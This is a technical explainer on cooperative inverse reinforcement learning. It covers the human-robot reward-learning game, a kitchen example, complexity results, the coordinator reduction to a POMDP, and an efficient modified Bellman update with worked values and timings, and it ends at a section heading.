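# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: efficient algorithms and the sample cost of learning a human's reward

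## The cooperative reward-learning game and the three costs of solving it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task when only the person knows what the task is. It is a game in which two players, conventionally called "the human" and "the robot", share one reward. A quantity known only to the human determines which outcomes earn that reward. The robot has to infer this quantity from the human's actions and be useful in the meantime.

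*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what people want rather than a faulty description of it. Later papers often call the model an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to the "hidden-goal MDPs" of Fern and colleagues (2014), which treated the human as part of the robot's environment. In CIRL the human is also a decision-maker, so the theory can describe her reasons for teaching the robot.

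Finding a good solution to such a game takes a lot of computation, and even a robot that has one may need to watch a good deal of human behaviour before it learns the reward. These are separate difficulties, though researchers use the word "sample" for parts of both.

### Rewards, plans and beliefs

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Its basic object is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 two steps from now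 counts as γ².

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Someone who has the Q-values for the best policy can act optimally just by picking the action with the largest one.

All of this assumes that someone has written down the reward function, and people are bad at that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

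Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions will usually fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle to choose among them, such as a prior probability over reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in relying on IRL alone to solve the alignment problem by having a robot watch people, infer their rewards and act accordingly. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning could learn to want coffee itself, rather than to fetch it for them. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's objective as the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, more fundamental flaw is that standard IRL assumes the human is simply getting the task done, which leaves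 no room for teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

The robot must plan without seeing the whole state. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP receives observations that depend on the state, and it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation given that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

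The agent does not know what it will observe, so it chooses among conditional plans, each of which specifies an action to take now and a response to each observation that might follow. A plan has a value in each possible state, and the list of these values is its alpha-vector. The plan's value at a given belief is the average of the entries in its alpha-vector, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state.

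### The game, element by element

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a kitchen example. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or waits. The human cannot tell the robot which dish she wants. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

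The formal definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has eight elements, and each has a counterpart in the kitchen.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The world states, which both players see | How much bread, meat and tomato is ready |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Add one unit of an ingredient, or wait |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | The same choices |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The counts rise by whatever the players add |
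| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which stays fixed during the game | Sandwich, soup |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 if the players prepare the dish she wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The prior: a joint distribution over the starting state and θ | An empty counter, each dish with probability one half |
| γ | The discount factor | A finished dish is worth more the sooner it is ready |

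The game begins with a draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and observe each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the players choose simultaneously, while *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human go first, so the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

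The robot never observes the reward in a CIRL game, although both players formally "receive" it. The robot's policy takes as input only the history of states and both players' actions, so the human's behaviour is its only evidence about θ. If the robot could observe its reward after every step, it could learn a good deal by trial and error without attending to the human.

Some closely related games change what the players know about the reward, so their results do not automatically carry over. In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward at the end of each round, and the human's preference may change from one round to the next. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the reward hidden from the robot, but the human does not know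 the reward function at the start either and has to discover it by trying the options.

A solution is a joint policy, one policy for each player, and the best one has the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. At each point in the game, the human's policy specifies a decision rule, which is a table that lists her action for each possible θ, such as "tomatoes if soup, wait if sandwich." The number of possible decision rules grows exponentially with the size of Θ, which is the main reason solving the game exactly takes so much computation.

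Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an optimal joint policy as the best the two players could do if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learned θ. Real people have not coordinated with their robots in this way. A weaker notion is the best response, the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other player. In an optimal joint policy, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, but two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less reward than some other pair. For example, two people can both keep going to the less convenient of two meeting places.

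### What one action tells the robot

How much the robot learns from a human's action depends on what it assumes about why she chose that action. The simplest assumption is that she gives an isolated demonstration, in which she acts optimally for her own task as if no robot were learning from her.

In the two-dish kitchen, Malik and colleagues have the robot start with meat. A human who wants soup, and who plans as though she were alone, needs all three ingredients and may start with any of them. If she wants a sandwich she may start with meat or bread. In each case she chooses at random among the suitable ingredients. Suppose that she adds bread. That action had probability 1/2 if she wanted a sandwich and 1/3 if she wanted soup, so from even odds the robot's belief in the sandwich becomes

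(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/5.

The robot has learned only a little. A plan that commits to the sandwich has the alpha-vector (1, 0), meaning it is worth 1 if she wants the sandwich and 0 if she wants soup. At the robot's current belief, the plan is worth 0.6 before discounting. Meat would have led to the same belief. Only tomatoes would have shown which dish she wants, because she adds them first only when she wants soup, and even then only one time in three. Averaged over both dishes, her first action leaves the robot unsure five times in six.

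A teaching (or "pedagogic") human chooses her actions partly for what they tell the robot. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues computed, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone. Here it causes no delay, because the robot's meat is already on the counter and each player can add one unit of bread at the next step to complete the sandwich.

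This works only if her partner is a pragmatic robot, one that interprets her actions as chosen to inform it. A literal robot, which expects isolated demonstrations, cannot learn from her waiting. It assigns waiting zero probability whichever dish she wants, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The pragmatic robot applies the same rule with a different model of the human. If she always waits when she wants a sandwich and never when she wants soup, seeing her wait once raises its probability that she wants a sandwich from one half to 1.

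Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define these agents in four levels. The first is a human who ignores the robot, and the second is a robot that takes her behaviour at face value. The third is a human who anticipates how that robot will update its belief and responds, and the fourth is a robot that interprets the behaviour it sees as coming from that human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not need these levels, because teaching emerges from the shared reward in their game. The human sometimes earns more by departing from efficient behaviour when the robot learns from the departure.

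Real people make mistakes, unlike any of these modeled humans. The usual way to account for this is to model the human as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's Q-value and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she acts at random. As β grows, she settles on the best action, or splits her choices evenly among those tied for best. For example, suppose she wants soup, and tomatoes have a Q-value of 1 and bread a Q-value of 0.5. The odds that she picks tomatoes over bread are only about 1.6 to 1 when β = 1, but about 12 to 1 when β = 5. A robot that models her this way will not rule out soup just because it saw her reach for the bread.

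Boltzmann rationality describes how noisily the human chooses actions. Whether she also teaches the robot depends on which Q-values go into the formula. Most IRL work uses the values she would compute if she were alone. Malik and colleagues use values that account for the robot's planned responses, so their noisy human can still teach.

Nor does a more reliable human necessarily help a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that there is a ceiling on what it can infer. Take two candidate goals with prior probabilities b and b′, and suppose that the true goal has k optimal actions, all of which are also among the m optimal actions for the other goal. Once the robot has seen one of them, its belief in the true goal tends, as β goes to infinity, to

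m·b / (m·b + k·b′),

which stays below 1. For a human who wants the sandwich, k is 2, m is 3 and the priors are equal, and the formula returns the 3/5 found above. The doubt comes from the overlap between the two tasks, and no amount of competence at either task removes it.

### Three costs

When a paper reports that an algorithm makes reward learning cheaper, the saving can fall on any of three quite different bills.

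One cost is the computing time and memory needed to work out a policy before any cooking starts. With two ingredients and more than three possible recipes, the standard exact method that Malik and colleagues tested used up their machine's 16 gigabytes of memory and returned no answer.

Another is simulated play. Many planners sample possible futures rather than enumerating them all, using a model of the human to choose her actions, and then average the results. In one comparison, Malik and colleagues gave each such planner 30,000 samples. Simulated play also takes computing time, but it makes sense to count it separately because the number of samples does not depend on the machine's speed.

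The third cost is human behaviour, meaning the demonstrations, corrections or ordinary actions that a real person must produce before the robot's estimate of the reward reaches a stated accuracy. This is the sample cost of learning a reward. Simulation cannot replace this behaviour, because the simulator draws each human's desired dish from the prior, so even thirty thousand simulated meals contain no information about what the real person wants.

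Papers use "sample complexity" for more than one of these costs, so a reader has to check what each paper counts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that conventional IRL methods can need a number of trial interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Its own methods avoid this by starting the learner's practice runs from states that the expert visited. This reduces the learner's interactions with its environment, but the expert still has to supply her demonstrations, and the paper describes earlier work on making the most of a fixed set of them as complementary. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) bounds yet another quantity. Its learner does not know how the environment responds to actions, so it uses its samples to learn both those responses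 and what the expert does.

A single system can also use human data at two points, first in training and then while helping a new user. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft. They recorded 18 episodes of five people building, half of them alone and half with an experienced player assisting, and used the recordings to fit a model of how people build. The assistant then trained in simulation with such models. When a new user wants to build a new house, the assistant still has to infer the design from her actions. The 18 episodes therefore don't measure how many actions a person must take before the assistant can infer what she wants.

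An algorithm can cut one of these costs without reducing the others. Malik and colleagues changed the planning calculation so that it takes exponentially less time and memory, and proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. But a robot following a given policy needs to see the same human actions whether the policy took a tenth of a second or several minutes to compute. In the two-dish kitchen, teaching lowers the share of first actions that leave the robot in doubt from five in six to none, but it doesn't make planning easier, since the planner now has to work out the human's behaviour and the robot's together. For their repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give separate bounds on the algorithms' running time and on how far the players' total reward falls short of a benchmark after a given number of rounds. Each round requires a real action from the human, however fast the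 algorithms run.

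## From a two-player game to a single planning problem

The players in a CIRL game share a goal, but a planner cannot simply treat them as one agent, because only the human knows which dish she wants. What the robot learns from her action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish. The planner therefore has to choose both policies together, considering all the dishes she might want at once.

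### Why separate observations make planning hard

The general model for such problems is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward but each must act on its own history of observations. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, one of whom observes θ at the start.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward over a limited number of steps. For an MDP, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP, the question is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers suspect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody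 has proved it.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the question is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and in the worst case any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. When n is 5, 2ⁿ is 32, and 2 to the power of 32 is about 4.3 billion.

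The proof uses a puzzle about covering an n-by-n grid with square tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for the position it sees. The agents lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if they name different tiles for the same position.

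If one agent could see both positions, it would only need to find two tiles that fit together. With separate views, each agent needs an answer ready for every position, and that answer must agree with any answer the other agent might give for any other position. The agents can guarantee no loss only if they have solved the whole puzzle in advance. A short description can specify an enormous grid, because n takes few digits to write down.

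### The imagined coordinator

In a CIRL game, the human's only private information is θ, which never changes, and the robot has none. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply a control-theory method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed for teams whose members share some of what they know (*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, 2012).

Their smallest example has two controllers who each act once. Both see a shared signal, each also sees a private signal, and every signal and action has two possible values. A controller's strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies per controller and 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator could instead see only the shared signal and give each controller a rule for turning its private signal into an action. There are four such rules per controller, which makes 16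 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the shared signal, so it has to compare only 32 pairs.

The same idea works over many steps. Applied to a CIRL game, it goes as follows.

1. Introduce a coordinator that sees everything both players see, namely the current state and all past actions, but not θ. At each step it gives the human a decision rule δ and the robot a single action.
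2. Treat the coordinator as the only agent in a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The coordinator's action is the pair (δ, aᴿ), and it observes the human action that results.
3. Solve this POMDP with a standard algorithm. After the human acts, Bayes' rule eliminates every θ for which δ prescribed a different action.
4. Remove the coordinator. Both players see what it would have seen, so each can work out what it would have chosen. The robot takes its assigned action, and the human looks up her own θ in the decision rule.

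In the two-dish kitchen, the rule "tomatoes if soup, wait if sandwich" reveals the human's dish at once, while "bread in either case" leaves the robot's belief at one half. The choice of δ therefore determines both what the human contributes to the meal and how much the robot learns about which dish she wants.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the players can carry out any coordinator strategy, and that a coordinator can reproduce any strategies the players might have used, with the same expected cost in both cases. The best policy for the coordinator therefore yields a best joint policy for the game.

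Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that every CIRL game with state set S and parameter set Θ has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any joint policy in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total discounted reward.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough." The reviewer objected that the robot is supposed to simulate the coordinator, even though the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human. But the robot can work out that whole rule without knowing θ, because only the human has to know which part of it applies. A second reviewer asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP, and Malik and colleagues later spelled out its states, actions and observations.

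### What the players need to remember

CIRL differs from other Dec-POMDPs in the size of its hidden state. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator has to track every history of private observations a player might have. A player who receives one of four private observations at each step could have any of 65,536 histories after eight steps. In a CIRL game with ten recipes, the human's private information has ten possible values, however long the game lasts.

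This implies Corollary 1 of the same paper, that there is an optimal joint policy in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the human uses only those and θ itself. The players can discard the rest of the history because the belief already contains everything in it that matters for the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further by making the human's policy depend only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy has this form, but the corollary is weaker, since it lets the policy depend on the robot's belief too. The difference matters when a signal leaves the world unchanged. Suppose the human can make a gesture that tells the robot which dish she wants. If her policy depends only on the counter and her recipe, it can't take into account that she has already made the gesture. A human who tracks the robot's belief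 would gesture once and then start cooking.

The corollary also applies only to policies chosen together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one player's policy uses the full shared history, the other player may need that history to predict what the first will do. A robot working with somebody who follows a different plan may therefore need to remember more than the optimal pair's belief.

### What the reduction costs

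The coordinator has few hidden states but many actions. At each step it picks one of |Aᴴ| human actions for every value in Θ and one of |Aᴿ| robot actions, so it has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| possible choices. In the kitchen, both players have four actions: add bread, add meat, add tomatoes, or wait.

| Possible recipes | Hidden states | Decision rules for the human | Actions for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
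| 2 | 2 × \|S\| | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 × \|S\| | 256 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 × \|S\| | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

The number of possible plans grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. A two-step conditional plan consists of an action now and a follow-up action for each of the four things the human might do. With the 64 actions in the two-recipe kitchen, there are 64⁵ such plans, or about 1.07 billion, before the planner discards any. With only the robot's four actions, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024.

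Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the larger action space and warn that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging." Malik and colleagues found a way to compute the human's best action during planning instead of searching through every decision rule.

Even a POMDP with few actions can be hard to solve. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP of limited length, unless P = PSPACE, which few researchers believe. They add that fast algorithms may still do well on many individual problems.

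Finding an exactly optimal policy is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). No algorithm can do it for every POMDP, even when later rewards are discounted. As Lusena and colleagues note, a planner can still stop once it has checked that its policy is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

### Helping a human whose behaviour is fixed

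Planning is simpler if the human's policy is given and the robot only needs a best response to it. Malik and colleagues describe a version of the kitchen in which the human chooses ingredients according to her recipe and what is on the counter, without considering what the robot has done or will do. The planner can then treat her as part of the environment. The recipe is still hidden and her actions are still evidence about it, but the planner chooses only among the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are. This is an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an "assistance POMDP."

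The single planning problem can still be hard. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) prove that helping a fixed human with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. This is as hard as the general POMDP problem, although the hidden goal never changes.

Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a task. The human and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the human's secret goal is to make one particular clause of a formula true. She sets her variables at random, so her actions reveal nothing about which clause it is. The assistant can be certain of succeeding only if it can make all the clauses true at once, however she sets her variables.

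Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological," since people's actions usually give some hint of what they want. They also study a more favourable setting in which the human does well on her own, always accepts useful help, and is never harmed by unhelpful actions. In this setting, a simple, short-sighted assistant does almost as well as one that knows her goal. The expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. If all goals are equally likely, this bound is the logarithm of the number of goals.

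If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's best response cannot by itself produce the teaching found in an optimal joint policy, because the human does not adapt to the robot. One remedy is to find the robot's best response to the human, then the human's best response to that robot, and so on. Nayyar and colleagues explain that this process can stop at two policies that are best responses to each other but are not the best joint policy.

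### A person who never agreed to the plan

Solving the coordinator's POMDP gives the best joint policy, but it does not specify how a robot should work with a person who has never seen that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing an optimal policy pair "is not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game." A real robot must also handle uncertainty about its partner's policy.

In the kitchen example, this can go wrong even when both players are competent. Suppose the robot always starts with meat, and the human's first action could follow either of two conventions.

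| She wants | First convention | Second convention |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Add bread | Add tomatoes |
| Sandwich | Wait | Add bread |

Under either convention, the robot learns exactly which dish the human wants, and the players can finish either dish in two steps, the fastest possible. But bread means soup under the first convention and a sandwich under the second. Suppose the human wants soup and follows the first convention, while the robot follows the second. She adds bread, and the robot concludes that she wants a sandwich. At the next step, the robot adds more bread while she adds tomatoes. They end up with two units of bread, one of meat and one of tomatoes, which makes neither dish.

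Each player has followed half of a different optimal joint policy. More computing power would not have helped, because the two conventions are equally good and nothing in the game's definition favours one over the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that there may be several optimal policy pairs, and leave the issue to future work.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their repeated game. They first study the computational problem by imagining a "meta-player" who chooses both policies, and give a fast approximate algorithm for it. They then study separately how two independent learners can learn to coordinate. The four levels of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac begin with a human who ignores the robot. These levels give the players a common starting point for choosing a convention, provided that the robot's model of the unassisted human is right.

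In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reduction assumes designers can program both players to follow a set policy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality" when one of them is a person. They suggest that it may still help in training people to be better teachers. A person does not need to learn a convention to work with an assistant trained with a model of real players, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues built, but the assistant may do poorly if the model misrepresents how that person communicates.

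## A Bellman update that drops the human's decision rules

The coordinator's planning problem is slow to solve because the planner tries every decision rule the human could follow. Malik and colleagues showed that this search is unnecessary. Once the planner has chosen what the robot will do after each human action, it can derive the human's decision rule by working out which action a competent human would take for each dish she might want.

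### From the standard backup to the modified one

Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, works backwards from the last step of the game. It uses the plans for each step to build and score plans that begin one step earlier, until it reaches the start. The scoring step is a Bellman update, or "backup."

Write α(σ, s) for the entry for state s in the alpha-vector of a conditional plan σ. If the plan's first action is a and its follow-up plan after observation o is v(o), the standard backup is

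α(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′, o | s, a) × α(v(o), s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and all observations o. It adds the reward in the present state to the discounted average value of the follow-up plans.

In a CIRL game the observation is the human's action, so P must include the probability that she takes each action. The planner could specify these probabilities in advance if she followed a fixed policy, but she responds to the robot's plan, so they change with it. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing her decision rule.

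Malik and colleagues take advantage of the order in which value iteration works. By the time the planner scores σ, it has already computed the alpha-vectors of all the follow-up plans. The human knows θ and can see the counter, so she knows the full state and needs no belief. Her Q-value for an action is therefore an average of known numbers:

Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α(v(aᴴ), s′).

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, which gives the modified backup:

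α(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × max Q(s, aᴴ, σ),

with the maximum taken over her actions. The planner now chooses only the robot's actions, and the human's decision rule comes out of the calculation.

In these formulas, the robot's follow-up plan depends only on the human's action. That is enough in the kitchen, where the two players' actions fully determine what is on the counter. If chance also affected the next state, the robot should be able to respond to the result it sees, so each plan would need a branch for every combination of human action and visible outcome. The same derivation would work, but there would be more plans to score.

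### One backup by hand

In this example, the two-dish kitchen has two steps left and γ = 0.95. As before, a sandwich needs two bread and one meat; soup needs one bread, one meat and two tomatoes; and the robot starts with meat. The planner works backwards, first scoring the robot's possible last actions for every state the counter could be in by then. Each pair of numbers below gives the value if the human wants the sandwich, then if she wants soup.

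| Her first action | Robot then adds bread | Robot then adds tomatoes | Robot then waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add bread | (0.95, 0) | (0, 0.95) | (0.95, 0) |
| Add tomatoes | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0) |
| Wait | (0.95, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Add meat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

These entries include a maximum over the human's last action. In the first row, the counter holds one meat and one bread. If the robot adds bread and the human wants a sandwich, her best move is to wait, which leaves exactly the right ingredients. The dish is worth 1, and one step of discounting reduces that to 0.95. The table omits the robot's option of adding meat because it would spoil both dishes in every row.

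One two-step plan for the robot is to add meat, then add tomatoes if the human added bread and bread if she did anything else. The planner reads her Q-values for the first step from the table.

| Her first action | Q-value if she wants the sandwich | Q-value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Add bread | 0 | 0.95 |
| Add tomatoes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0 |
| Add meat | 0 | 0 |

The largest number in each column is 0.95. The empty counter gives no reward, so the modified backup gives the plan the alpha-vector (0.9025, 0.9025). The plan is worth 0.9025 whatever the robot believes, and no plan can do better, because neither dish can be ready in fewer than two steps.

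The second table also shows why a human who wants a sandwich might begin by doing nothing. Under this plan, the robot treats bread as a request for soup, so waiting is the only first move that gets her a sandwich. Waiting works as a signal here even though no one programmed the planner to use it as one.

If the robot adds meat and then tomatoes regardless of what the human does, the alpha-vector is (0, 0.9025), which is worth about 0.45 at even odds. If it adds meat and then bread regardless, the alpha-vector is (0.9025, 0.9025) again. Both dishes contain meat and at least one unit of bread, so the robot can supply those and leave the rest to her. The pair can therefore cook either dish without the robot learning which one she wants, provided she knows the robot's plan. A human who planned as though she were alone might start soup with meat and spoil it.

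### Why the result is still optimal

Malik and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that value iteration with the modified backup finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. The proof relies on the human knowing θ. Given the robot's plan, she can compute her Q-values, and the maximum inside the backup selects her best action. The update therefore never eliminates the optimal action, so the best remaining plan is optimal overall.

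The human's action also affects what the robot learns. If the planner picks her best action for each dish separately, could the resulting combination of actions leave the robot unable to tell which dish she wants?

The coordinator's calculation shows why not. For a fixed robot plan, the expected value is an average over the dishes, weighted by the robot's belief. The sandwich term depends only on what she does when she wants a sandwich, and the soup term only on what she does when she wants soup. The best decision rule for that plan therefore maximizes each term separately, which is what the maximum in the backup does. If the resulting actions give the robot too little information, the plan's value is low, and the planner will choose another plan whose responses make clearer actions worthwhile.

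In the example above, the coordinator would have combined the same robot plan with 16 decision rules. The rule "tomatoes if soup, bread if sandwich" gives (0, 0.9025). The rule "tomatoes if soup, wait if sandwich" gives (0.9025, 0.9025), and none of the other 15 gives a higher value in either entry. The modified backup computes the same pair using eight Q-values. With ten recipes, it would need 40 for each counter, while the coordinator would have to try over a million rules.

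The argument fails if the human can't see everything that matters. She must then take the same action in all states she can't tell apart, and an action that suits one might be wrong for another. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which both the human and the assistant may see only part of the world. They note that finding an optimal pair of policies in these games is NEXP-hard in general, as it is in Dec-POMDPs.

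### How much work it saves

Theorem 2 states that the modification cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor on the order of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The proof uses the fact that the work in one step is proportional to the number of actions the planner has to consider, which falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| for the coordinator to |Aᴿ| for the modified planner.

Elsewhere in the paper, Malik and colleagues describe exact POMDP algorithms as "exponential in the size of the action space," which seems to contradict the proof. Counting plans clears this up. Suppose that the planner has already built a set Γ of follow-up plans. A new plan needs one robot action and one member of Γ for each thing the human might do, so there are

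|Aᴿ| × |Γ|^|Aᴴ|

new plans. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe the same construction for POMDPs in general, in which the planner forms every combination of one follow-up vector per observation. For a given Γ, doubling the number of robot actions doubles the number of new plans, as the proof of Theorem 2 assumes. Over several steps the effect is much greater, because Γ itself grows. But for a fixed number of steps the total is still a fixed power of the number of actions, so "exponential" is too strong. The exponential growth is in the number of observations and, for the coordinator, in the number of recipes.

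The modified planner still faces a great many plans. With four actions for each player there are four one-step plans.

| Steps in the plan | Modified backup | Coordinator, two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |
| 3 | about 4.4 trillion | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

These are counts before the planner discards any plans. The second column doesn't depend on the number of recipes, which affects only the length of each alpha-vector. But the number of human actions is still in the exponent, because the robot needs a response to each action. Adding an ingredient therefore increases the computation much more than adding a recipe does.

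Malik and colleagues reported timings in 2018 that fit this pattern. They measured how long plain value iteration and their own version each took to find the best robot policy in kitchens with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard value iteration | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
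| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

When they added a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the modified one took five seconds.

The speed-ups in the table are larger than the factor in Theorem 2. With two ingredients the human has three actions, so that factor is 9 for two recipes and 27 for three, but the measured ratios are about 63 and 3,550. This is probably because the factor applies to a single step in which both methods start from the same set of follow-up plans, whereas the coordinator carries a larger set into each new step. If these games lasted two steps, the coordinator would have had about 530,000 plans with two recipes, 43 million with three and 3.5 billion with four. The 81-fold increase from two recipes to three is close to the 89-fold increase in running time. With four recipes, 16 gigabytes of memory would leave less than five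 bytes per plan.

The baseline was fairly weak, however. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012) describes solvers that discard useless plans while combining follow-ups, which avoids storing the full list. Malik and colleagues did not test such a solver on the coordinator's problem. It would still have had to handle every decision rule, so it could hardly have kept up as recipes were added, but it might have solved problems with more than three.

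A planner can also save work by using the fact that only θ is hidden. Malik and colleagues say their update could be combined with methods for "mixed-observability" problems, which keep a belief over only the hidden part of the state. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) acknowledge the exponential improvement but still consider exact planning intractable for a robot that must compute its strategy while working with someone.

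### Humans who make mistakes

The modified backup assumes that the human always takes her best action. Malik and colleagues relax this by replacing the maximum with an average:

α(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × Σ π(aᴴ) × Q(s, aᴴ, σ),

where π(aᴴ) is the probability that she takes action aᴴ. The only condition is that π must depend on her Q-values. Boltzmann-rational humans satisfy it, as do "epsilon-greedy" ones, who usually take the best action but occasionally pick at random. The calculation costs no more than before. An earlier method by Fisac and colleagues (2017) handled only Boltzmann-rational humans and, according to Malik and colleagues, came with no guarantee of optimality.

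If the human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, the alpha-vector for the robot plan worked out above falls from (0.9025, 0.9025) to about (0.860, 0.876). The soup entry is higher because bread and tomatoes are both good first moves for soup, whereas only waiting works for the sandwich.

When a planner repeats a backup with this kind of average until the values settle, the solution may not be unique. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a decision problem with two states and two actions in which repeated Boltzmann backups have two different stable solutions. The algorithm of Malik and colleagues avoids this problem by working back from a fixed last step, so it computes each value only once.

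### Whether the planner may still discard dominated plans

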